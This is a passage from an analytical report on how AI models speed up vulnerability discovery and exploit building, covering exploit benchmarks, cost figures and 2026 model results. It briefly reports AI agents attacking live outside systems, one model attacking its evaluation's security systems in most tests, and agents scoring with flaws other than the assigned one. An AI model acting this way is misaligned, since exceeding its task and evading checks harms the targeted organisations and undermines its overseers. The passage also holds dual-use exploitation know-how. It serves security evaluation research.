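| Confirming the flaw | 15% | 10× | 1.5% |
| Gaining a foothold | 15% | 10× | 1.5% |
| Chaining | 15% | 3× | 5.0% |
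| Making it reliable | 10% | 2× | 5.0% |
| Whole job | 100% | 5.7× | 17.5% |

Forming a suspicion used to be the longest step, but with AI it takes much less time than chaining. Doubling the speed of that step again would raise the overall speedup only from 5.7 to 6.1, whereas doubling the speed of chaining would raise it to 6.7. A developer whose new model is better at spotting flaws therefore can't assume it has improved as much at producing exploits.

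The factor also depends on what an evaluator counts. In the two-step example, if AI speeds up only discovery, counting vulnerabilities gives a factor of ten, and counting finished exploits gives 2.2.

The formula counts only the researcher's hours. An agent that takes all night to do a job that would take a researcher an afternoon still raises the rate, because the researcher can spend that afternoon on something else. But the same budget has to pay for the agent. If a team spends a fifth of its budget on AI, it can pay for only four-fifths as many researcher hours, so a tenfold increase in the rate drops to eightfold.

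False alarms can even make a step slower than before. Lbath and colleagues report that the share of confirmed reports ranged from about 5 percent at curl, a program for transferring data, in 2025 to 97 percent at wolfSSL, an encryption library. At 5 percent, someone has to check about 20 reports to find one real flaw. If people do those checks by hand, even suspicions that take no effort to produce may save very little time.

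After finding a flaw, defenders must still write, test and install a patch. Lbath and colleagues suggest that finding flaws may no longer be what limits defenders, since many of the flaws that outsiders report in bulk remain unfixed. If so, faster discovery alone would do little to speed up repairs.

### Heelan's case for industrial exploit generation

In January 2026, the security researcher Sean Heelan argued in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that AI could make exploitation much less limited by the number of hackers available. He calls a task industrialised when an organisation's output depends on how many tokens it can use on the task rather than how many hackers it employs.

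For AI to raise the rate of discovery and exploitation, an agent must be able to search for solutions without human help, in a suitable environment and with the right tools. It also needs a fast, accurate and automatic way to check each solution. Exploit development meets both conditions well, and checking is simple because a test can look for an effect the program should not allow. In some of Heelan's tests, the program could not normally open a network connection, so a connection proved that the exploit worked.

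Heelan adds that the search is easier to industrialise if agents can do it offline. An attacker can install a copy of the target software on a private machine, let agents make thousands of failed attempts there, and use only the exploit that works.

He tested the argument on QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. An agent he had built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had already found a zero-day vulnerability in it, so no public exploit existed to copy. He then gave the flaw to agents based on Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and set up six scenarios with different protections and goals. Some of the rules prevented the agents from relying on a known memory layout, which also forced them to deal with part of the reliability problem.

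The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Both read source code, debugged, and used trial and error to turn the flaw into a way to read and change the program's memory. They solved most of the scenarios in under an hour. Heelan ran each agent ten times with a limit of 30 million tokens a run, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5.

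In the hardest scenario, Heelan removed the interpreter's file functions, turned on several layers of protection, and had GPT-5.2 try to write a file. The successful run took just over three hours, used 50 million tokens and cost about $50. Heelan puts the true cost nearer $150 because he was running four agents in parallel. He had not seen the agent's solution described anywhere, though he suspects that some professional exploit developers know it.

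Heelan gives two caveats. QuickJS has at most about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and is at least ten times simpler. The agents also used known gaps in the protections rather than inventing new ways to defeat them. He points out that human exploit developers usually do the same, so the second caveat weakens the result less than the first.

The experiment is strong evidence that agents can turn a flaw into a working exploit unaided. But it used one flaw in one program, and no human team attempted the same scenarios, so it doesn't show how much agents speed up the work. It also didn't require agents to find a second vulnerability, which an exploit chain against a phone or browser often needs. Heelan published his code and raw data, so other researchers can repeat the work on harder targets. He wants AI developers to report how many tokens they used attacking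 software such as Firefox or the Linux kernel, and how many exploits they got, even if they got none.

Heelan's argument applies less to the later stages of a cyberattack. Breaking into a live network, moving between its machines, keeping access and stealing data all require an agent to search inside the victim's systems, where one wrong action can alert the defenders and end the operation. Heelan compares this with the work of engineers who keep large online services running, where a mistake might delete the main database. He knew of no company that had fully automated that work, and he thought that if one did, attackers could probably automate much of theirs. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which agents attacked live outside systems over days to weeks, suggests that these later stages are easier to automate than they looked in January. Karnofsky's vulnerability tripwire doesn't require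 them.

### Diminishing returns

Spending ten times as much on a search may bring far fewer than ten times as many flaws. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) studied two widely used fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer could find the same flaws in half the time. But to find a steadily growing number of new flaws in the same time, it needed exponentially more machines. Böhme and Falk estimated the effect of extra machines by rescaling the times in their recorded runs. They assumed that the machines would share their discoveries instantly, so a real search would need more machines than they estimated.

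Their explanation is that some flaws are much easier to find than others. If each attempt has a chance pᵢ of finding flaw i, then n attempts should find Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ] flaws on average. Suppose the chances are 1 in 10 for the first flaw, 1 in 100 for the second, 1 in 1,000 for the third, and so on. Ten attempts would find 0.8 flaws on average, a hundred would find 1.7, and a thousand would find 2.7. Each tenfold increase in effort adds about one flaw. The pattern disappears if all flaws are equally hard to find, or if there is only one flaw.

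The exception for a single flaw largely reconciles this result with Heelan's. His agents had a fixed problem and needed any solution that worked. In Böhme and Falk's model, the chance of reaching one particular goal rises roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, until success becomes likely. More spending may therefore steadily improve the odds of exploiting a known flaw, while each additional new flaw costs more to find than the last. Heelan also claims that more tokens bring more discoveries, citing OpenAI's experience with its bug-finding project Aardvark. That is compatible with diminishing returns, because the fuzzers also kept finding more flaws as machines were added.

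Whether the result applies to models that reason about code depends on how reasoning changes the chance of finding each flaw. Böhme and Falk asked security practitioners about their findings, and several replied that how hard a flaw is to find isn't fixed. A fuzzer that understands a file format, for instance, may find flaws with a small fraction of the usual effort. In the example above, a method that made every flaw 100 times easier to find would find two more flaws at each level of effort, but the next one would still take ten times as much. If reasoning helped most with the rarest flaws, the effort needed would rise more slowly. With chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 20, 1 in 40 and so on, a tenfold increase in effort would add about three flaws.

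AFuzz gives some early evidence that some bugs are harder to find than others. Park and Yun took 21 bugs that their system had found and ran it again five times on the past flaw that had led to each one. At the highest effort setting, the full version found the bug again in 32 of 105 attempts. If every bug had the same 30 percent chance of being found on each attempt, the system should have found about 18 of the 21 again, but it found 15. Unequal difficulty would produce a gap like this, though the gap is small enough to be luck. The test probably understates the inequality, because it included only bugs the system had already found.

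Agents also repeat themselves. AFuzz records the ideas it has tried in each part of the code and rejects new proposals that match. When Park and Yun removed the past flaws that normally guide the search, 19 to 27 percent of the proposals were repeats, compared with 1 to 8 percent with guidance. An agent with a memory can avoid some of the waste in a fuzzer's random search, but it can still run out of good ideas. Spending more doesn't guarantee better results either. In Lu and Chen's baseline tests, one agent solved all ten tasks for $8.58, while another agent using the same model solved five for $49.34.

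Studies disagree on whether a program eventually runs out of flaws. Lbath and colleagues cite one that found no clear depletion in mature software and another that found a decline in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits. They see no sign of exhaustion in the public records for 2026. But those records combine thousands of programs, so the total can keep rising even as flaws become harder to find in each well-searched program.

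Diminishing returns also limit the acceleration factor, which is calculated as if each finding took as much work as the last. In the tenfold example, a team that went from 10,000 attempts to 100,000 would find 4.7 flaws instead of 3.7, a factor of only about 1.3. Researchers who want any flaw can switch to a program nobody has searched, but those who want high-value flaws have fewer alternatives because many of these flaws are in a few products that skilled people have searched for years. An evaluator can measure this effect by running the same model on one hardened target with budgets of, say, $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000, and comparing how many new flaws each increase brings.

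## Tests on vulnerabilities that were already known

Most published tests of an AI system's hacking skill begin with a flaw that somebody else has found. The evaluator installs an old, unpatched version of the program on an isolated machine and gives the agent some information about the flaw. The agent must trigger the flaw or build an exploit from it, and an automatic test checks whether it succeeded. Because the old version never changes, evaluators can give the same tasks to every new model and compare the results. They can't do this with current software, because nobody knows in advance which flaws it contains.

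In the picture-viewer example, such a test would start after the researcher had noticed the missing check. It mainly measures the later steps, from confirming a flaw to making an exploit reliable.

### Three benchmarks

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) requires the agent only to cause a crash. The benchmark contains 1,507 flaws that OSS-Fuzz found in 188 open-source projects, all of them memory errors that sanitizers can detect. In the standard task, the agent receives the unpatched source code and a description of the flaw (median length 24 words). It must write an input that crashes the unpatched version but not the patched one, because an input that crashes both has probably hit a different flaw. The paper cites earlier research in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report.

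Taking control of a program requires much more than crashing it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures an agent's progress toward control with 16 abilities on five levels. At the lowest level, the agent's input reaches the faulty code. It then has to trigger the flaw, gain some control over memory inside V8's sandbox (a walled-off region that contains the damage from such flaws), get out of the sandbox, and finally run code of its own. The benchmark uses 41 flaws in V8, with the sandbox and the other standard protections switched on. The agent gets the patch but no input that triggers the flaw. The grading program sets new random challenges for every submission, so an agent can't earn credit by claiming an ability or by copying a memory address from an earlier run. Each model gets three attempts per flaw, and the main score combines what it achieved across all three.

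ExploitGym covers more kinds of software. Of its 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent starts with an input that already triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into an exploit. Each target contains a secret that can be read only by code with privileges the agent isn't supposed to have. If the agent obtains the secret, an AI judge reads the record of the run to check that the exploit used the assigned flaw.

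| | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information given | Description | Description and patch | Description and triggering input |
| Required result | Crash | Running the agent's own code | Running code with forbidden privileges |
| Protections in the main test | Not relevant | On | Off |
| Best Claude Opus result | 67% | 0 of 41 | 15 of 898 |
| Mythos Preview result | 83% | 18 of 41 | 157 of 898 |

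The CyberGym scores come from *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber tests in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview looks like a moderate improvement on Opus 4.6 on CyberGym, but it built more than ten times as many exploits as Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym. CyberGym misses most of this difference because it only tests whether a model can trigger a crash.

Scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable, even for the same software. Mythos Preview used 44 percent of ExploitBench's V8 flaws to run its own code with the sandbox on, but solved only 21 percent of ExploitGym's V8 tasks with it off. ExploitBench allowed three attempts and supplied the patch. ExploitGym also includes many flaws that fuzzers found, some of which may be impossible to exploit. Some of its tasks have no known working exploit, so nobody knows the highest possible score.

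### The change between models in 2026

Anthropic's first widely reported figures for Mythos Preview came from a test on known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*, Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 runs. Both models repeatedly attacked the same set of flaws, so the 181 successes show how reliably Mythos Preview could exploit them and don't represent 181 different vulnerabilities.

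The agents attacked the engine on its own, without the browser sandbox that normally separates a hostile web page from the rest of the computer. A success was therefore only part of what an attacker would need against an ordinary Firefox user. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's follow-up from May, says that the strongest models of February 2026 could barely develop exploits even in simulations with most defenses disabled. It also says that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it in April.

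ExploitBench partly answered the objection about missing protections. Four of the eight publicly available models in its first test could trigger some of the flaws but rarely got further. The other four gained some control inside the V8 sandbox but almost never got out. GPT-5.5 used one flaw to run its own code, but only when it worked through Codex. Mythos Preview got out of the sandbox using 21 flaws and ran its own code with 18 of them. Cheng and colleagues raise the 18 to 21 when they include runs in which the test program prompted the agent to keep going.

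Lee and Brumley think the public models lacked the necessary reasoning, because many runs failed with much of their budget unspent. But an agent that stops early may simply have given up, a problem that *Stopping Is Not the Limit* examines with the same benchmark. With prompting, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, but it still didn't run its own code on any of them. Giving up early therefore explains some of its shortfall, though probably not the large gap between it and Mythos Preview. Prompting made Gemini 3.1 Pro worse. It gained control inside the sandbox on 8 flaws instead of 16, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures.

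*ExploitGym* measured the effect of standard defenses by repeating every solved task with them switched on. Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 solved tasks to 45, and GPT-5.5's fell from 120 to 21. The defenses stopped most of the exploits, but enough still worked to be a concern even on a fully protected machine. Mythos Preview solved more tasks overall, but GPT-5.5 solved more kernel tasks, both with the defenses off (22 against 12) and with them on (8 against 3).

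When the testers extended the limit from two hours to six for two of the models, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, but the stronger model, Mythos Preview, was still solving new tasks near the end. Its score of 157 therefore understates what it could do with more time.

### From a published patch to control of a Linux machine

An attacker who exploits n-day vulnerabilities usually has a patch and a short public notice, but no input that triggers the flaw. Anthropic approximated this situation in a test that Help Net Security also describes. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 100 Linux kernel flaws with CVE entries from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 as potentially exploitable and built privilege-escalation exploits for more than half of them. Such an exploit lets someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine ("root" access).

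In one case, the model completed an exploit chain in less than a day for under $2,000, starting with only the flaw's CVE number and a reference to the relevant code change. Skilled researchers have historically needed days to weeks to turn a known flaw into an exploit, so the model may have made this step several times faster. The comparison is loose because no researcher worked on the same flaws on the same budget.

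Even so, the result makes the delay between a patch's release and its installation more dangerous. The phone owner in the earlier example installed an update 40 days after its release. An attacker who needed three weeks to build an exploit would have had 19 days to use it, while one who needed a day would have had 39.

### What 948 Linux exploits cost

OpenAI's November 2026 post *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a much larger exercise. Agents using a model that OpenAI had not yet released searched the latest version of the Linux kernel for flaws themselves. Only the later stages resembled a test on known flaws, because separate agents received each suspected flaw and had to reproduce and exploit it.

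Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) gives the results of each stage. Agents first narrowed the search to about 7 percent of the kernel's code and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Other agents reproduced 1,724 of them in 30 hours. Agents then wrote 1,169 working root exploits, which OpenAI grouped by flaw into 948 distinct vulnerabilities. They also demonstrated 291 information leaks. The scan and the manual analysis together took 10 days. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) gives 30 hours in its headline as the time taken to generate the exploits, but that figure covers only the reproduction stage.

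Using the model cost $1,213,430, or just under $1,280 for each of the 948 vulnerabilities. ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* also reports the costs of two other runs, one from July with GPT-5.6 Sol and one against the version of Linux in kernelCTF, a Google program that pays for kernel exploits.

| Run | Exploits | Model cost | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 166 | $513,690 | $3,095 |
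| Unreleased model, October | 948 | $1,213,430 | $1,280 |
| kernelCTF version of Linux | 21 | $32,936 | $1,568 |

The October run produced 5.7 times as many exploits as the July run but cost 2.4 times as much. The cost per exploit therefore fell by a factor of 2.4, which is a fairer measure of the improvement than the count. Even this may understate the gain, because the later run targeted code that had gone through three more months of hardening, according to Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026). Lee and Brumley's figures suggest a similar cost per exploit for a different target. Mythos Preview's runs on ExploitBench cost about $204 each, so 123 of them would cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws it fully exploited.

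The $1,280 average spreads the cost of every failed lead over the successes, some of which were surely much easier than others, so someone couldn't count on getting a particular exploit for that price. With diminishing returns, the next hundred exploits in the same code would probably cost more apiece. The total also covers the information leaks and a patch for each of the 948 flaws, which an attacker wouldn't need, but it leaves out the salaries of the people who built the system and reviewed its results. OpenAI regards its figures as an upper limit because it expects better tools to lower them.

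The average also doesn't show what the exploits are worth. OpenAI compared the result with the $20,000 and $70,000 that two hacking contests had paid for exploits of this kind, which would value the whole set at between $18.9 million and $66.3 million. That calculation assumes that buyers would pay full price for the nine-hundredth exploit, but contests pay so much because such exploits are scarce. The kernelCTF run is a better guide. Infobae reports that Google's program accepted 26 exploits of this type in 2026. A single run costing about $33,000 produced nearly as many candidates, 21, but Google had not accepted any of them.

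All 948 vulnerabilities also require an account on the machine. None would let an attacker in from the internet, so each would normally be one part of a longer chain of exploits. OpenAI now advises treating a low-privilege account on an unpatched system as equivalent to root access for a well-resourced attacker. If that is right, this kind of vulnerability is no longer scarce, and the definition of high-value used here would gradually exclude it. Evaluators who want to measure the effect of AI should therefore value each kind of flaw as it was valued before AI made it plentiful.

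By the end of the exercise, kernel developers had already patched 61 of the 948 flaws and were preparing fixes for another 43, while 299 more were under public discussion. If these groups don't overlap, other people knew about 43 percent of the flaws. This is much higher than the short-term rediscovery rates in the RAND study, and it fits Chauvin's prediction of overlapping finds.

In a sample of 166 exploits, OpenAI found ten techniques that neither its researchers nor the outside kernel experts it consulted had seen before. This is an advance on Heelan's result in January, when his agents relied on known gaps in the protections. However, OpenAI is reporting on its own product and kept the details private.

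### Scores that mislead

A model's training data may describe the flaws it is later tested on, a problem that evaluators call contamination. For an old flaw, the data can include the patch, a researcher's explanation and sometimes a complete exploit.

Wang and colleagues checked for contamination by comparing how often each model reproduced flaws that became public before and after its training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9 percent of the earlier flaws and 12.5 percent of the later ones. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7 percent of the earlier flaws and 5.6 percent of the later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the later groups for the four models contained only 88 to 142 flaws, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

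ExploitBench's random challenges make it harder to earn credit by copying. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions with memory addresses written directly into them, and none earned credit for it. The challenges can't detect a copied idea, though. Lee and Brumley accept that models recalled general techniques, as human experts do, and don't claim to have ruled out memorization in every case. But one of Mythos Preview's exploits is hard to explain by recall. Lee had privately discussed the same plan of attack with the person who wrote an earlier exploit for that flaw, and they had dismissed it as too complex. He knew of no public information about the technique.

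OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench. Because some of the flaws in ExploitBench might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. On these flaws, Astra ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer output tokens. It also found and used two zero-day vulnerabilities during the test.

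The newer flaws make recall an unlikely explanation for Astra's lead. But twenty tasks are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If a model solved ten of them, its true rate on similar flaws could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent. The test is also internal to OpenAI, so outsiders can't repeat it, and the software flaws it uses will no longer be new to later models that train on data from the summer of 2026.

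Agents can also succeed by exploiting a flaw other than the one assigned. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview obtained the secret in 226 tasks but used the assigned flaw in only 157. GPT-5.5 obtained it in 210 and used the assigned flaw in 120. Often an agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby, and occasionally it had given up on the assigned flaw and searched for another. The programs were old versions, so some of these other flaws may already have been public, which makes the extra successes only weak evidence of discovery. OpenAI saw the same problem in an early run of its Linux system. Of 200 exploits that the agents reported as successful, 20 had used a different zero-day from the assigned one, and only human reviewers noticed.

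OpenAI's agents began their July 2026 attack on Hugging Face during a run of ExploitGym. OpenAI later adapted the benchmark's hardest tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of the assigned target. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. A high score is therefore hard to interpret without checking how the agent earned it.

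### Why failures were once more informative than successes

When Wang and colleagues first ran CyberGym in 2025, the best results were around 20 percent. Such a score was reassuring, because an agent that can't trigger a flaw described to it is unlikely to turn an unknown flaw into an exploit. CyberGym could therefore serve as a quick test for the tripwire.

Failure on these tests was always limited reassurance, because a model may fail by refusing the task or giving up. ExploitGym recorded 36 refusals from GPT-5.4. Opus 4.7 solved only 7 of the benchmark's tasks, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, and its run records show that it often concluded early that a flaw was impossible to exploit. A model that fails at exploitation may still be good at discovery, which could trigger the tripwire by itself. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model had become better at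 identifying vulnerabilities but remained substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

By 2026, models scored too high on these tests for the results to be reassuring, and some results no longer distinguished one model from another. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview, which hid a large difference in exploitation skill. CyberGym appears in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, but not among the five capability tests in the Opus 5 card. Lee and Brumley published ExploitBench in May, and by September, less than four months later, Astra had a perfect score.

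ExploitBench counts a flaw as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, so models with different reliability can get nearly the same score. A model that succeeded in 70 percent of its attempts on every flaw would have a 97 percent chance of solving each one (1 − 0.3³ = 0.973), and would be expected to solve about 40 of the 41. A model that succeeded in 95 percent of attempts would nearly always solve all 41, and an attacker with only one chance would much prefer it. Harder targets, smaller budgets and single attempts can reveal some of this difference. Reporting the cost of each success also helps, because costs can keep falling after scores have reached their maximum.

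None of these changes would test whether an agent can find a flaw that nobody has pointed out. Wang and colleagues began to test this by withholding the description. GPT-4.1's success rate then fell from about 9 percent to 3.5 percent, although the agent got no credit for finding any flaw other than the target. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to 920 flaws in 139 projects, with tasks that run from discovery to a patch.

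Cheng and colleagues ran a similar test on 12 smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. The exploits had become public after the models' training data ended, and the agent had to find a way to steal the money without being told where the flaw was. Mythos Preview succeeded with all 12 within eight attempts each and took $35 million in simulation, about 75 percent more than the next-best model. But the evaluators had chosen contracts they knew to be vulnerable. An agent that searches current software may use up its whole budget on a program that contains no useful vulnerability.

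## Searches for unknown vulnerabilities in current software

An evaluator tests whether an agent can find an unknown flaw by giving it a program in current use, usually with its source code, and asking for a vulnerability. Because the evaluator has no known answer to compare with the agent's report, they must confirm the report in other ways.

A working demonstration is the quickest way to confirm a suspected flaw. If an input crashes the program while a sanitizer is checking for memory errors, the error is real. The program's maintainers then judge whether the flaw affects security and how severe it is, which a crash alone doesn't show. Their patch is further confirmation, because maintainers rarely fix a fault that isn't there. Patches can take months, though, and published totals often mix patched flaws with reports that no person has read.

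These searches avoid most of the contamination problem. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that a model can't have memorized a flaw nobody knew about.

The first well-known results came from purpose-built systems. In November 2024, Google announced that its agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a widely used database. The developers had fixed it in October, on the day they received the report and before the faulty code reached an official release. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran its AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to August 2025. *Can you just vibe vulnerabilities?* describes it as a contest among 42 teams to build fully autonomous systems for finding and patching flaws. For the final, the organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs. The finalists' systems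 found 54 of these and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that had not been planted, which are the contest's only evidence about searches of current software.

### From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview

By early 2026 a general-purpose model could find such flaws without a purpose-built system. Anthropic's security team put Claude Opus 4.6 in a virtual machine with ordinary analysis tools and no special instructions. The model found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. Some were in code that fuzzers had tested for years, and Anthropic says a few had gone unnoticed for decades. VentureBeat reports that the model sorted its findings and removed duplicates before people reviewed them, and that outside professionals later helped validate them.

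Anthropic then worked with Mozilla, which makes Firefox. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reports Claude Opus 4.6 Discovered 22 New Vulnerabilities in Mozilla Firefox* (2026) adds that the model identified some of the memory errors within about 20 minutes. The 22 came from 112 reports. Carlini and colleagues say that Mozilla confirmed all 112 as real bugs, but four out of five were not vulnerabilities.

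Anthropic used a simple method to search for vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. Each agent worked in a container cut off from the internet, with the program and its source code, and was essentially asked to find a security vulnerability. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Each agent then took a different file, starting with the highest-rated, so that they wouldn't all find the same flaw. Another agent read each report and discarded bugs that were real but trivial.

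The best-known result is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. An attacker could use the flaw to crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary internet connections. Anthropic ran the search about 1,000 times for less than $20,000 in total, which also produced several dozen more findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that that figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed.

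The flaw's age suggests that it was hard to find, though it may only mean that few people had looked at that code. Carlini and colleagues, discussing a 17-year-old flaw in another operating system, FreeBSD, say that models can search files that people skip because they assume somebody has already checked them.

The FreeBSD flaw is also a better example of a high-value vulnerability. It gives anyone on the internet full control of a file server without a password, whereas the OpenBSD flaw only lets an attacker crash a machine. Mythos Preview found the FreeBSD flaw and wrote the exploit in several hours, with no human help after the initial request. However, several protections that normally stop this kind of attack did not apply to that part of FreeBSD, so the result is weaker evidence about hardened targets than it first seems. An outside company had also got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same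 flaw, with a person guiding it.

Linux was harder to exploit. Mythos Preview built nearly a dozen exploit chains, each combining two to four vulnerabilities, that gave an ordinary user root access. It also found flaws that an attacker could trigger over the network, but even after several thousand scans it couldn't exploit any of them remotely, because Linux's layered defenses stopped it. In several browsers, the model on its own found the flaws and built the first stage of an exploit. Anthropic's staff then worked with it to extend the attacks. One resulting chain let a web page write to the core of the visitor's operating system.

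### How much outsiders have confirmed

Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands more high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Outsiders had confirmed very few of them by then, and maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities. Security contractors working for Anthropic had reviewed 198 reports. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of them and were within one level of it in 98 percent.

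The estimate of thousands assumes that the unreviewed reports are as good as the 198 reviewed ones. This is uncertain because Anthropic sends the findings it considers most severe for review first, so the 198 were probably not a random sample.

Anthropic also published hashes of some of its secret reports and exploits. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and changing the document changes the code. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Outsiders can then use the hash to check that the document existed in April. Until the release, they can't tell whether the flaw is real.

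Mozilla has given the clearest confirmation from a software maker. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that searching Firefox with Mythos Preview led to 271 fixes, about twelve times the 22 from Opus 4.6. Mozilla said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, but this matters less for the tripwire, which concerns speed.

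Reports to the Linux kernel's security list also rose, from two or three a week to five to ten a day, according to Willy Tarreau, who maintains part of the kernel (InfoQ, 2026). That is 12 to 35 times as many. Tarreau said most of the reports were correct, so the rise wasn't only false alarms, but they came from many people using different tools and therefore don't confirm any one developer's total. At the same time, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had several hundred Linux crashes that he hadn't had time to check and was holding back from the maintainers.

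By October the number of unchecked findings was much larger. Antipov (2026) reports in *Claude нашёл 23000 потенциальных уязвимостей. Люди успели проверить меньше 2000* that Claude had found 23,000 potential vulnerabilities and that people had checked fewer than 2,000 of them. More than nine out of ten had not been checked, so 23,000 is not a count of confirmed vulnerabilities.

Public records show clearer signs of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source developers early access to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organizations recorded 142 percent more high and critical vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent more in May. Partners' accounts vary. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Amazon's cloud division said more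 cautiously that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models and had helped it find "additional opportunities" to strengthen well-tested code. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged Glasswing into a wider system of access tiers in October.

### Exploit chains against hardened targets

In September 2026, OpenAI published evidence about its model GPT-6 Astra, some of it from an expert-led assessment. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built an exploit chain that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to gain root access from an ordinary account. OpenAI's benchmark of recent V8 flaws asked only for exploits of known flaws, but Astra also used two zero-day vulnerabilities, which formed part of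 an exploit chain.

Outsiders can check very little of this because OpenAI doesn't name the browser or the operating system, or say what the experts did. An earlier result is easier to verify. OpenAI's researchers used another model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to find two flaws in V8 that could be combined to corrupt memory and escape the sandbox. Google fixed the problem and gave it a CVE number, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026).

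Anthropic gave more detail in October in *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), which describes five attacks that an unreleased research model developed over several months. The next table draws on The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026), which compares Anthropic's account with public records.

| Target | Effect of the attack | What the attacker needs | Public record |
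|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Runs code outside the sandbox | A visit to a web page | Google credits Anthropic and Claude for some fixes |
| Safari | Reads data from other sites where the user is signed in | A visit to a web page | Apple credits Anthropic and Claude |
| Android | Copies photos from a locked phone | The phone and a USB connection | None found |
| Windows | Crashes a server repeatedly | A server that accepts HTTP/3 requests | A CVE entry that names no finder |
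| Linux | Runs commands as root, with no login | A server with a multipath TCP listener | A CVE entry |

The Windows entry doesn't quite match Anthropic's description either. Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) notes that the entry places the flaw in the part of Windows that handles web requests, whereas Anthropic places it in the kernel's code for QUIC, a network protocol. Both may describe the same flaw.

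The five attacks differ a lot in value. The Chrome chain used four vulnerabilities to defeat successive layers of protection in one of the best-defended programs in wide use, which is very close to what Karnofsky's tripwire describes. The Windows attack gives no access to data and needed only one flaw, as Punto Informatico's *Claude ha hackerato Chrome, Safari e Android in pochi secondi* explains. The Linux attack gives the most access but works only on servers with an uncommon feature switched on. It still marks progress since April, when Mythos Preview failed to exploit any Linux flaw remotely.

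The wider Chrome search is also easier to check than the thousands of findings announced in April. Kumari reports in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that Google assigned CVE numbers to 62 of the findings and patched all 62, which were of high or critical severity. They included 21 flaws that an attacker could use to take over the process that draws web pages, the first link in a Chrome attack chain, and 13 ways out of the sandbox, the second link.

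### How much people helped

Anthropic says the October attacks needed only initial prompting and little human involvement. It doesn't say what people did at each step, and The Hacker News points out that readers can't check how much of each chain the model built alone. Critics had raised the same doubt about the April results, including a sceptic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*

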